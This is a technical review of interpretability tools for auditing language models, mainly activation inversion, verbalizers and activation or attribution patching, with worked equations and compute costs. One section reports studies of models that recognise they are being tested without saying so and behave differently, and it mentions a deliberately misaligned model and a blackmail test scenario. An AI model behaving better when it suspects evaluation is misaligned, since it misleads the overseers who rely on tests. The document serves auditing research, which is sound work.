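Activation inversion looks for text that would produce a given activation. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write such text for Qwen3.6-27B. For a direction $v$ and a passage $x$, the score is

$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

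where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The model first learns from activations paired with the text that preceded them, and from SAE directions paired with the passages that activate them most. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for passages with high scores. Computing a score takes one forward pass of the target on the new passage, so this training needs no backward pass through the target either.

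On 400 activations from unseen text, the passages reached an average cosine of 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.87 when the researchers kept the best of 64. These figures exclude the part that all activations share. The best passage in a 10-million-token corpus reached 0.60. Two methods that use the target's gradients to search for text also did worse, and they took 82 and 280 times as much GPU time per activation as writing all 64 passages. These ratios exclude the GPU time needed to train the writer, which an auditor would have to spread over many activations.

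The passages can also help identify an unfamiliar direction. In one test, another language model saw eight passages for each of 334 steering vectors, which are directions that push a model's output toward a concept. It picked the right concept from ten candidates 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% when it saw descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. The difference is small, but an auditor with read access can also check a passage directly by running it through the target model and comparing the activations, which isn't possible with a description. Even a matching passage doesn't show what later layers do with the activation, and someone still has to work out which part of the passage matters.

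### Who can build these tools?

An auditor can use any of these tools with only recorded activations, but building one in the usual way requires the target's weights. Karvonen and colleagues made each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it reads. Both modules of a natural language autoencoder and the model that writes passages for activation inversion also start as copies of the target. An auditor without the weights therefore depends on the developer to train the tool.

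The auditor then also has to trust the developer's tool. Activation inversion has an advantage because the auditor can check the passages on the target even if the developer trained the model that wrote them.

Models fine-tuned from an open model are an exception. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to fine-tuned versions without retraining, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully. An auditor could therefore train a tool on the open original and use it on activations from a closed version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released autoencoders for several open models.

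An auditor can't yet count on reading a closed model's activations with a tool built from an unrelated open model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Ministral 8B to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, its accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when the reader was a copy of Llama. The test covered only one pair of small models and one layer, so it doesn't show that the approach can't work. Karvonen and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which models did interpret another model's activations, although one of the projects found that models explain their own activations better.

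### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

Before releasing models, Anthropic has used verbalizers to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use, and its written reasoning may not reveal that it recognized the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to add type hints (optional annotations in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The models still behaved differently on test-like and ordinary tasks, with a difference of 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

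Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports how often the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers first removed conversations whose instructions mentioned testing. They then ran a verbalizer on the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply, and a language model graded the descriptions. In 6.5% of turns, only the description indicated awareness of a test. In 0.8%, only the model's written output did, and in 0.3% both did. A further 9.4% were ambiguous. In 28.7% of conversations, there was some awareness that the model had not put into words.

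Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the other widely cited figure, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of programming problems, the figure was 26%. The two analyses differ in several ways, so the 16% does not show that Opus 4.6 was more suspicious than Mythos Preview.

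| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Simulated audit conversations | Destructive-coding test |
| What counts as one case | One turn | One transcript |
| Activations described | The colon after "Assistant" | 50 random tokens of the replies |
| Awareness only in the description | 6.5% | 16% |
| Awareness in the model's words | 1.1% | 0% |
| Awareness found in ordinary use | About 0.3% of Claude Code turns | 4% of Claude Code transcripts, under 1% of Claude.ai transcripts |

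The Opus analysis counts a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicates it, so checking more tokens would probably raise the rate. The rates in ordinary use are low, so false alarms probably don't account for most of the result. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

The verbalizer also misses a lot. In 1.1% of turns in the Mythos analysis, the model wrote that it might be in a test, and the descriptions picked this up in only about a quarter of those turns. Some of the suspicion may have arisen after the colon, but that can't explain every miss. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, and even descriptions of tokens next to those remarks showed no awareness. Descriptions that don't mention a test are therefore weak evidence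 that the model hasn't noticed one.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. They measured more awareness in tests than in ordinary use. Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic left the measured rate the same or lowered it, though several of the changes were within the noise. Adding a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered it.

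Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that these checks can't show that the model holds a belief, because an activation that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. This is a realistic worry, since Devbunova's probe had learned to recognize the format of benchmarks. The weak agreement between an evaluation-awareness probe and the verbalizer in Mythos Preview's system card adds to the worry. The measurements support the more modest conclusion that the model represents something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, often without mentioning it. That is still useful to an auditor who wants to know which tests look artificial.

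### How much of the text is invented?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions from four autoencoders released by Anthropic into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a source that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained three different invented names.

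These figures make the descriptions look worse than they are. The check counts any claim that the source doesn't support as an error, so it could penalize a correct statement about the model's own processing. A language model that saw only the description could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and it answered questions about topic, grammar and similar properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

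The training objective helps explain this combination. If a passage concerns a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king can still help the reconstructor find roughly the right activation. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be false. Lek and colleagues also show that the objective ignores some true information. When activations have unit length, the lowest possible average error for a description $z$ is

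$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that could have led to $z$. A description that rules out half of the possibilities without changing this average earns no extra reward. Their alternative, which has the reconstructor remove noise from an activation, slowed the growth of unsupported claims during training while keeping most of the gain in useful information.

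It is unclear whether longer training leads to more unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues found more of them as reconstruction improved in three open models, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. The two groups also used different graders.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it is repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. An auditor can use both findings with read access alone. But the researchers tested them only on claims about the input, which they could check. The findings may not hold for claims such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", which matter more to an auditor.

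Training for accuracy has the same limitation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones near the end of training, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. They told their grader to ignore claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

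### Does the text reveal more than the input does?

Li and colleagues argue that an activation readout, even an accurate one, is useful only if it conveys privileged information, meaning information about the target model that an auditor could not get from the model's inputs and outputs. They tested whether earlier successes met this standard.

They first gave the reading model the original text in place of the activations. Across the six kinds of factual question, Llama averaged 0.64 with either input, while Ministral averaged 0.68 with the text and 0.61 with the activations. They then trained a model to recover the input from Llama's activations and answered the questions from the recovered text. This method roughly matched or beat the trained reader on four of the six kinds. A reader could therefore have done well on these tests by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

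To separate the target model's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target on biographies of fictional people with invented attributes. Readers that had not been trained on the biographies scored zero on every attribute. The researchers also trained a reader, but not the target, on the invented facts. A reader that reported only what the target's activations contained should have failed, but this one used its own knowledge to give the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

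Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the biography test. They fine-tuned targets on 100 fictional people, gave each target only a person's name, and had an oracle built from the original model answer questions about that person. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The oracles had never seen the biographies, and the prompt did not contain the answers, so the improvement over the untrained reader is good evidence that some information came from the activations. The Taboo results support the same conclusion. However, the open targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what those models had learned.

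Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess an author's age group, an author's native language or the period of a book, either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations as it read the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, so the descriptions brought out something that Qwen represented but could not readily report. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen. An auditor who wants to know about the author should therefore have a stronger model read the text, but the descriptions can help show what Qwen picked up from it.

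Auditors often want to predict how a model would behave if its input were different. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others that tested whether several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, could predict if an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The methods did no better than predictions made from the transcript alone.

Li and colleagues' objection still applies to the misaligned Haiku experiment. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained the fictitious Oxford study. When it described an activation from a chocolate recipe as an example of reward-model bias, it may have drawn that link from the activation or from its own weights. The source matters if an auditor wants to claim that the target was representing reward models in its activations while it wrote the recipe,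 but not if the auditor only wants to discover what the target has learned, because the verbalizer's knowledge of the study came from the target. An auditor could investigate the source by giving the same verbalizer activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts. If it still mentioned the study, the mention would have come from its own weights.

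## Can an auditor show cause and effect with forward passes alone?

An auditor can show cause and effect with forward passes alone if they can edit the model's activations. Activation patching, the standard causal test in interpretability, uses only forward passes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same results faster, so an auditor without gradients mainly loses speed. Activation patching takes a separate run for each component, which is practical for attention heads even in large models but usually not for individual neurons.

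### One patch, step by step

The experiment needs two similar prompts that lead to different answers. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives the corrupted prompt, which a model should complete with "John". The metric $m$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three forward passes:

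1. Run the clean prompt, record its activations and compute $m_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and compute $m_{\text{corrupted}}$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the clean run, and compute $m_{\text{patched}}$.

The effect of the patch is $m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$, and the restored fraction is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

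Suppose the clean metric is 3.0, the corrupted metric is −1.0 and the patched metric is 1.8. The patch restored 2.8 of the 4.0 lost to corruption, so $R$ is 0.7, or 70%. The fractions for different components need not add up to 100%, because if one head feeds another, patching either can restore the same part of the answer.

A patch tests only what differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence that ends "is the leader of". Patching will find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. An auditor needs one prompt that already produces the worrying behaviour and a close variant that doesn't, so patching can help explain a known failure but is a poor way to look for an unknown one.

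Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that the metric can be an internal value, such as a probe's score, instead of a value taken from the output. An auditor with a probe for evaluation awareness could use its score as the metric to find out which earlier components produce the signal.

### If the auditor can only record activations

The third run requires write access. With read access alone, the auditor can still do the first two runs and compare them to rule out some components. If an activation is identical on both prompts, swapping it would change nothing. In a model that processes text from left to right, every activation before the first token that differs is identical. In the IOI example, the auditor can therefore ignore everything before the second "John". But a large difference in a component's activations doesn't show that the component affects the answer, because later layers may not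 use the information.

An auditor who has the unembedding matrix can also use direct logit attribution, but it captures only direct effects. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in AtP* that activations at earlier token positions have no direct effect on the next-token prediction. In the IOI example, direct logit attribution therefore misses the heads that detect the repeated name, because they act at the position of the second "John".

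The auditor can also vary the prompt and compare the replies. This causal experiment shows how the prompt affects the replies, but not which part of the model is responsible. To test a component, an auditor without write access has to ask the developer to run the patch.

### What to put in a component's place

An auditor can also start from the clean prompt and remove a component's contribution. This is called ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement value.

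| Method | Replacement value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Zero has no special meaning for most activations |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a dataset | The model may never produce the average |
| Resampling ablation | The component's value on another input | The result depends on which input the auditor picks |

Replacing a component's output with zero or an average can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. If the behaviour then disappears, the component may have been carrying the relevant information, or the strange value may have disrupted later layers. Resampling reduces this risk because it uses a value the model computed on a real input, and Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it. Some risk remains because the rest of the model is processing a different prompt.

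Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter by comparing two ways of corrupting a prompt, swapping a key word for a similar one and adding random noise to the word's embedding. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect of patching a group of MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, noise made one head that helps with the task appear to harm it. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had broken the head. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to distrust a finding that appears under only one kind of corruption.

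### Backup components

Restoring a component in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it in a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose components A and B both feed C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either input is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it.

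The second case occurs in real models. When researchers ablate the heads that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task, other heads that are normally inactive start copying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 1.0 to the metric would then appear to add only 0.3. An auditor who ablates a component and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

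Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend running the search in both directions, noising and denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to groups in which every member is needed, while those found only by denoising belong to groups in which one member is enough. This needs no gradients and takes roughly twice the compute of a patching search in one direction. The auditor has to set the thresholds of the two searches carefully, because a mismatch puts some connections in the wrong group.

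Some heads also make the right answer less likely, so corrupting them improves performance. An auditor's explanation that leaves out these heads can appear to account for all of the behaviour, or more, even while missing many of the components that help.

### The metric can change the result

Heimersheim and Nanda consider the difference between two logits the most reliable metric, because components add to the logits roughly linearly. Probabilities are less reliable, since a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse for exploring because it ignores any contribution too small to change the top answer.

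The logit difference can also mislead. In the worked example, the corrupted model's logit for "John" is higher by 1.0. A patch that only damaged the model until the two logits were equal would move the metric from −1.0 to 0, and the formula would give 25% restored. The auditor can catch this by checking the two logits separately, which takes no extra runs.

### From single components to a circuit

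A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Ordinary patching can't show the connections, because a changed activation affects every later component that receives it. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component, the receiver. It can therefore show whether head A acts on the output through head B, or acts directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. To trace a whole circuit, the researcher first treats the output as the receiver and tests every head as a sender. The researcher then treats the heads with large effects as the next receivers, and continues back toward the input.

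Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It takes a set of clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$, and works as follows:

1. Record all activations on the corrupted prompts. Let $G$ be the full model, drawn as a graph of components and connections, and let the candidate circuit $H$ start as a copy of $G$.
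2. Go through the components from the output back to the input. For each connection into a component, replace what it carries with the value from the corrupted run, which gives a smaller candidate $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts and compute the KL divergence $D$ between its normal predictions and the candidate's. This number is zero when the predictions match and grows as they move apart.
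4. Remove the connection permanently if
$$D(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau .$$
Otherwise put it back. The circuit is whatever remains at the end.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

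ACDC is less dependable than this result suggests. It never retests a connection it has removed, so the order of testing can affect the outcome. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that a similar greedy search often got stuck with needlessly large circuits in a model that fits equations to data. ACDC's accuracy also depends on the metric. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the task's own metric, the AUROC for recovering the hand-made circuit fell from 0.853 to 0.461 (below chance) on the number task and from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, so some of ACDC's apparent errors may be mistakes in those circuits.

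Testing a finished circuit takes much less compute than finding one. The auditor corrupts everything outside the circuit at once and checks whether the behaviour survives, which takes one patched run per prompt. If a developer reports a circuit found with gradients, this test would probably reveal an important component that the developer had left out. It can still miss an omitted backup component, since the behaviour may survive without it.

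### What a full survey costs

An exact survey of $k$ components over $n$ prompt pairs takes about $nk$ forward passes, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. The clean and corrupted runs add only $2n$ passes, because the auditor can reuse their recorded activations for every component.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A 32-billion-parameter model would have roughly 1.65 million neurons and 3,200 heads, though the exact numbers depend on its design. This estimate assumes a standard transformer with 64 layers and 128 dimensions per head. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, each layer has about $12d^2$ weights and $4d$ neurons, so $d$ is about 6,450.

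| Model | What the auditor patches | Components | Forward passes for 100 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Heads | 144 | 14,400 |
| GPT-2 Small | Connections | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 32 billion parameters | Whole layers | 64 | 6,400 |
| 32 billion parameters | Heads | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 32 billion parameters | Neurons | 1.65 million | 165 million |
| 32 billion parameters | Neurons at each of 100 tokens | 165 million | 16.5 billion |

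A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a 100-token prompt and the larger model, that is 6.4 trillion operations, or 0.016 seconds on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion per second. The survey of heads would take about an hour and a half of GPU time, the survey of neurons about 730 hours, and the survey of neurons at each token about 73,000 hours. Real experiments are slower because no software uses a GPU's full capacity all the time. GPU time also grows quickly with prompt length. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla for a single 1,024-token prompt.

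Researchers who can compute gradients sometimes run exact tests anyway, even though these take more compute. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, used activation patching because gradient-based estimates had not produced circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour well. To limit the compute needed, the researchers searched only for attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit.

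### Cheaper searches without gradients

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to patch large parts first. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, moving to smaller components where the effects are large, and using path patching last. Suppose an auditor patches all 64 layers of the larger model and finds that five matter. Testing the 50 heads in each of those layers takes 250 more runs per prompt pair, or 314 in total instead of 3,200. However, a layer with one helpful head and one harmful head may show no overall effect, so the auditor would not test its heads.

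Kramár and colleagues tested groups that don't follow the model's structure. In their Blocks method, the auditor divides the components into random groups, patches each group as a whole, and tests individual members of the groups with the largest effects. If $k$ important components are hidden among $N$ and each group has $B$ members, the number of runs is at most about

$$\frac{N}{B} + kB,$$

which is smallest when $B = \sqrt{N/k}$. For 20 important neurons among 1.65 million, the best group size is about 290, and the search takes about 11,500 runs instead of 1.65 million. This is optimistic. It assumes that the effect of patching a group is the sum of its members' effects and that the unimportant neurons have almost no effect. In practice, 290 small effects can hide a large one or add up to a false alarm. The Hierarchical method arranges groups inside larger groups, so the auditor can skip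 most of the small ones.

With many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend subsampling. In each run, the auditor patches a random set of components on a random prompt pair, including each component with probability $p$. The estimated effect of component $c$ is

$$\hat I(c) = \bar I_{\text{with } c} - \bar I_{\text{without } c},$$

the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Every run therefore provides some information about every component. If components interact in pairs, the estimate is off by $p$ times the sum of $c$'s interactions, so small sets give less biased estimates but noisier ones.

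In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, the group methods found the most important components with fewer runs than patching components one at a time, and attribution patching needed fewer still. Kramár and colleagues also use the averages from subsampling to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component they haven't tested individually. This use may matter more to an auditor, who could use the same calculation to support a claim that the search missed no component with a large effect. The limit applies only to patches of single components, so the search could still have missed a group of backups that matters only as a whole.

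Reusing computation also reduces the work. A patch in layer 40 leaves the first 39 layers unchanged, so the server can start from their stored values. If patches are spread evenly over the layers, this saves about half the work. The server can also store and reuse the results for all the text before the prompts first differ. An auditor working through a developer's interface gets these savings only if the interface supports them.

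Sparse autoencoders can reduce the number of patching tests, because most features are inactive on any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons, which would cut the number of tests by a factor of 20 to 50. These figures are for a small model, and the autoencoder's reconstruction errors could hide part of the effect.

An auditor can also discard unpromising heads before patching. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) scores heads by multiplying the size of each weight by how much its input differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. This takes a few forward passes and no gradients, but it requires access to some of the weights. Combined with an older filter, it reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation needed for path patching by 60% to 93%. The scores could not replace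 patching, because in GPT-2 Small the *APP* filter alone kept only about 86% of the heads that path patching had identified, and its circuits were still too large.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) replaces most of the patching with algebra. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split the activation of a chosen head into two parts,

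$$a = \beta + \gamma .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the head's average activation on a reference set of prompts, and $\beta$ is the deviation from that average on the current prompt. They then carry both parts forward through the model, with a rule for each kind of operation. For a linear step with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the rule for $\beta$ is

$$\beta' = \beta W + \frac{|\beta W|}{|\beta W| + |\gamma W|}\, b ,$$

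and the rule for $\gamma$ has the same form. Each part thus receives a share of the bias in proportion to its size. In attention, $\beta$ receives only what the $\beta$ parts produce by themselves, and every mixed term goes to $\gamma$. The part of the final logits that comes from $\beta$ is the head's estimated contribution to the answer. To find heads that act through other heads, the algorithm adds the highest-scoring heads to the circuit and then searches for earlier heads that contribute to them.

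The researchers compared CD-T with ACDC and a version of attribution patching on IOI, the number task and a Python documentation completion task. CD-T took seconds on one GPU, while ACDC often took hours. CD-T recovered the heads in the hand-made circuits with an average AUROC of 0.97. Attribution patching was about as fast and slightly less accurate on two of the three tasks. CD-T was particularly good at finding backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely. The hand-made circuits still reproduced the models' behaviour better than CD-T circuits of the same size.

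These tests were small, with two tasks on GPT-2 Small and a third on a four-layer model without MLPs, and the search covered only attention heads. Each decomposition takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and the algorithm runs one for every candidate head in every round. The compute required therefore still grows with the number of components, and a search that takes seconds with 144 heads could take far longer in a large model.

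CD-T also isn't a causal experiment. The two parts always add up to the true activation, but the researchers chose how to divide the bias and the mixed terms, and a different choice would give different scores. A high score gives an auditor a reason to patch that head.

The bigger obstacle for a forward-only auditor is access to the weights. CD-T needs no backward pass, but its equations use the model's weights at every step, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run a backward pass anyway. The auditor could ask the developer to run the decomposition on its own servers. With write access to the input of every linear step, the auditor could in principle also obtain $\beta W$ without seeing $W$, by subtracting the output recorded for an input of zero from the output recorded for an input of $\beta$. This would take many extra runs for each head and lose much of the speed that makes CD-T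 attractive.

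## How accurate are the gradient shortcuts that a forward-only auditor goes without?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects that activation patching measures exactly. In language models, the estimates usually identify most of the important attention heads, but they can be far off about how much the most important ones matter. In one robot-control model, they had no significant correlation with the exact effects. Researchers check the estimates against activation patching, which an auditor with write access can already run. Without gradients, the auditor is therefore slower and covers less of the model, but is no less accurate.

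### How one backward pass scores every component

Let $m(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the input fixed. A patch changes $a$ by $\delta = \tilde a - a$, and a Taylor expansion splits its effect into

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \nabla m(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta + \dots$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as $a$ changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Its estimate is exact if the metric is linear in $a$, and close if the patch is small or the metric curves only slightly.

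Two forward passes, one on each prompt, provide $\delta$ for every component. One backward pass is enough because there is only one metric. Backpropagation calculates the gradient at each layer from the gradient at the layer above:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_\ell} = \left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}\right)^{\mathsf T}\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{\ell+1}}.$$

A backward pass computes a gradient at every activation in the model. Scoring a component then takes only a dot product.

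*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which scores connections in the same way. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. The circuit is the $k$ connections with the largest scores. The same three passes cover all roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small.

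The gradient estimate fails completely with some metrics. For example, the KL divergence between a model's normal and patched predictions is zero before any patch and can never be negative. The unpatched model is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every estimate is zero too. Exact patching still works with KL divergence, the metric ACDC uses.

### Why a straight-line estimate can fail

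Suppose $m(a) = \tanh(a)$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 1 and −1, and a patch changes $a$ from 3 to 0. The true change is $\tanh(0) - \tanh(3) = -0.995$. The slope at 3 is $1 - \tanh^2(3) = 0.0099$, so the estimate is $-3 \times 0.0099$, or about −0.03. The component accounts for almost the whole metric but gets a score close to zero. If the patch instead changes $a$ from 0 to 3, the starting slope is 1 and the estimate is 3, about three times the true change.

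Kramár and colleagues found that attention can saturate in the same way. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query (the vector that helps determine where the head attends) has almost no effect, but replacing the whole query could still move the attention elsewhere. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights with the replacement query or key and uses the gradient only after that. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

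AtP* also addresses errors caused by cancellation. Suppose a component directly adds 1.0 to the metric and indirectly, through later layers, subtracts 0.9. Its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, which is ten times too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer removes the effects that pass through it, so they can't cancel the others. In two of the worst misses that this step corrected, the direct effect was 5 times the total effect in one case and 12 times in the other.

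Both problems can make an important component score near zero. That is worse than overrating an unimportant one. Researchers normally check the highest scores with exact patches, so they would soon notice an overrated component, but they have no reason to check one that scores near zero.

### How well do the estimates match exact patches?

Syed and colleagues found that, on a Python documentation task in a small model, the gradient estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. Even so, edge attribution patching recovered circuits that researchers had identified by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Choosing a circuit depends on how the scores rank the connections, and that ranking can be useful even when the sizes of the scores are wrong. Edge attribution patching followed by ACDC on the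 remaining connections worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested attribution patching on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The median error was 4% to 7% for attention heads but above 40% for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more at once. Errors were also larger for the components that mattered most. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of exact scores, and it was highest on factual recall.

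Attribution patching's errors can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, a head that detects repeated names in the IOI task has the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The overall ranking was still good, with 19 of the true top 20 heads in the estimated top 20, but a researcher who kept only those 20 would have missed this head.

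Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the patch rather than to the patched component. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using $f''(z)$ to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%.

This explanation fits attention heads well, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear step and any curvature has to come later. It is less convincing for neurons. By the chain rule, the curvature with respect to a neuron's input $z$ is

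$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2m}{df^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dm}{df}\,f''(z).$$

A fair local correction would multiply $f''(z)$ by $dm/df$, the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output. The correction they describe leaves this factor out.

Their other results suggest that the activation function accounts for much of the error. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, but in Pythia-2.8B the median error of the estimate was 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs. Only the input estimate has to approximate the activation function. Attribution patching on neurons can therefore avoid most of this error by scoring outputs instead of inputs.

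The worst mismatch between gradient estimates and exact patching effects comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of layers in the part of each model that generates movement. The gradient estimates closely matched the exact effects for GR00T N1.7 ($r = 0.946$), but did not correlate significantly with them for π0.5 ($r = 0.089$, $p = 0.49$).

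Prompts with swapped directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimates were near zero or slightly positive, while exact patches showed clearly negative effects. Leaving these prompts out raised the rank correlation only to 0.25, which was still not significant. Each patch covered a whole layer's attention output, and straight-line estimates are least reliable for large patches, so they may be less inaccurate for single heads in chat models. But the same procedure worked for one model and failed for the other, and exact patches were needed to tell which.

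### What do the repairs cost?

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average along the path from the old activation to the new one:

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla m(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt .$$

The integral is exact, but in practice researchers approximate it with a few points. In the tanh example, the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.994, so three points give an estimate of −0.994, which is very close to the true effect.

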